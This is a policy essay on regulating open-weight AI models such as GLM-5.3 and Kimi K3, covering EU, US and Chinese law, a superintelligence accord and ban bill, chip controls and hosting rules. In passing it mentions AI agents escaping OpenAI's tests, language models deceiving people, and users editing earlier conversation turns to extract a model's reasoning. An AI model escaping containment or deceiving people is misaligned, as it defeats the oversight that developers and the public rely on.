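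Training compute has become a poor guide to a model's ability. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 is below the compute limit, while the original GPT-4, a much weaker model, is above it.

GLM-5.3 may be below the limit too. It uses 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for each token, and by a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Training would therefore reach 10^25 operations after about 42 trillion tokens (6 × 40 billion × 42 trillion). Z.ai hasn't disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, so outsiders can't easily check. The usual exemption probably wouldn't apply either, because Noze reports that the model's licence adds a clause to the MIT terms that takes effect above $10 billion. Z.ai would then have more paperwork because of a commercial condition unrelated to safety.

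A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the code acknowledges the difficulty of monitoring published models and directs developers towards safeguards before release and clear warnings to users. The French developer Mistral, which publishes many of its models, reportedly committed to the code. A fine is a serious threat to a company with customers in Europe, but less so to a company abroad that only posts files there.

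### American and Chinese law

In 2024, the US Commerce Department considered restricting open weights after President Biden asked it for recommendations. Its report found no need for restrictions "right now" and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew (Fortune, 2024). That was reasonable given the models of the time. But Zhang points out that government bodies have no clear mechanism for deciding when to restrict release, even though they recognise it as one of the strongest safeguards. When GLM-5.3 arrived two years later, there was still no agreement on what monitoring would have to find to trigger a restriction.

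California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules from January 2027 but requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The main duties in both laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and neither law forbids those companies to publish model weights.

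Meta easily exceeds the revenue threshold, so these laws can cover its open models as well as its closed ones. They are less likely to cover the strongest open-weight models, which come from China. SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 17 times the estimate for Kimi K2.5's training. A developer can report only the incidents it hears about, which may be very few when people run its model on their own computers.

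China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* says they focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and pay less attention to testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. The national cybersecurity standards committee has since gone further, according to Tse and colleagues, by recommending that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses.

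Licence restrictions are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Chinese users used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

### The ban on Chinese models that didn't happen

In August 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the US government opposed export controls on open-weight models. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) summarized the position as exporting such models rather than banning them. Kimi K3 tested that policy in July 2026 because it was a strong open model from China.

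U.S. officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist of Chinese developers, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites The New York Times. After Silicon Valley protested, the government shifted to making American models more competitive. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a slower approach that relied on government purchasing rules, the threat of blacklisting, and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models.

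By July 24 the government was defending open weights in general while accusing Moonshot of distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the government act against particular companies without restricting open models broadly. By mid-October the government still hadn't put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Zhou instead describes a mix of purchasing limits and technical measures. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning.

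These measures protect American companies' technology and the government's own computers. They do almost nothing about criminals who download a Chinese model.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, and officials presented the framework to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others on August 4. It exempted open-weight models, though officials said they might include them later (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" because it depends on cooperation and isn't meant for labs in adversarial nations (Axios, 2026, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*).

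That explains why the framework can't apply to Moonshot, but not why American open models should be exempt too. The case for testing before release is stronger for open models, because developers can fix a closed model later if a test missed something, but they can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

The government also kept the framework secret. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Her bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in such an agency.

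### Rules aimed at superintelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control: a company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for breaking into systems, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the whole arrangement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

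The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It has since become somewhat more definite. On December 3 the White House said the six companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

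Despite its name, the accord covers frontier models in general and doesn't limit how capable they may become. Its controls suit the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests because those agents ran on the company's own machines. An auditor could also check a model before a company published it, but the company would have nothing to monitor afterwards.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law that would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. The law, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

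The bill's definition of superintelligence is broader than Bostrom's. It includes AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI. It also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. A developer releasing open weights would therefore have to consider how other people might modify the model, as well as how it behaved on release.

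The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help people design weapons of mass destruction or to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Read literally, that could cover models already on sale. In February, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state weapons programmes, and language models have been able to deceive people for years. The agency would need to set a threshold for each ability.

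It would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. Destroying one is possible while the weights are in one company's data centre, but not once thousands of people have them.

Some employees of leading AI companies support Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Casar acknowledged the objection that the United States shouldn't pause before other countries agree to. The bill would require the government to seek such agreements, but the American pause would take effect without them.

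### Downloads from abroad

If California, the EU or any other jurisdiction prevents a company from publishing a dangerous model's weights, people there can still download an equivalent model from a country that allows publication. The rule delays access only until an equivalent appears, which has recently taken a few months. The delay is longer if the only developers close to the frontier are in that jurisdiction.

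One option is for countries to agree on testing. Amodei wants mandatory tests that include China, and Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 together before its weights were released, which shows that governments can jointly test a foreign model, but they had no power to delay the release. A useful agreement would require the Chinese government to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, perhaps based on a test that Americans had helped design. The United States would have to accept the same in return, but Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

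Even if both governments agreed, developers could publish in a third country. That seems a smaller problem for now, since few countries have companies that can train a frontier model.

Chip controls don't need China's consent. The United States already bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. A rule of November 16, 2026 tries to close this gap. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users. Exports of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will face extra licensing requirements. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as much closer scrutiny of sales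 to third-party data centres. (The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.)

Chip controls can slow the training of the next model, but they can't affect weights already public. They also become less effective as training becomes more efficient, as it did with Kimi K2.5. If controls doubled a five-month lag to ten months, defenders would gain five useful months, but the same model would still arrive. The controls may also make China less willing to agree on testing.

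Rules on hosting services would let a government regulate the use of foreign models in its country. Tse and colleagues think download sites and hosting companies are the main places left for identity checks and monitoring once a model's weights are released. Such rules could work better for large models than for small ones, because many users of a model like GLM-5.3 rent it from a host. A government could require hosts to add filters, keep records and ban customers who use a model to attack people, much as closed developers do.

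These rules would probably stop many casual attackers but few serious ones. A criminal group with its own hardware would escape them all, and anyone else could try a host abroad. Copies also lose their labels as people pass them on. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that a model's use restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version. Law-abiding users would also give up some of the privacy that made them want an open model.

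Of these answers, only stronger defences work equally well no matter who published the model. A hospital with patched software is harder to attack whether the attacker uses GLM-5.3, a stolen copy of Claude or no AI at all. A company that checks orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous one without knowing which model helped the customer. But defences cost money, take years and reach the weakest organisations last. Frontier models have been improving much faster than hospitals replace their computers, and nobody can stockpile a vaccine against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.
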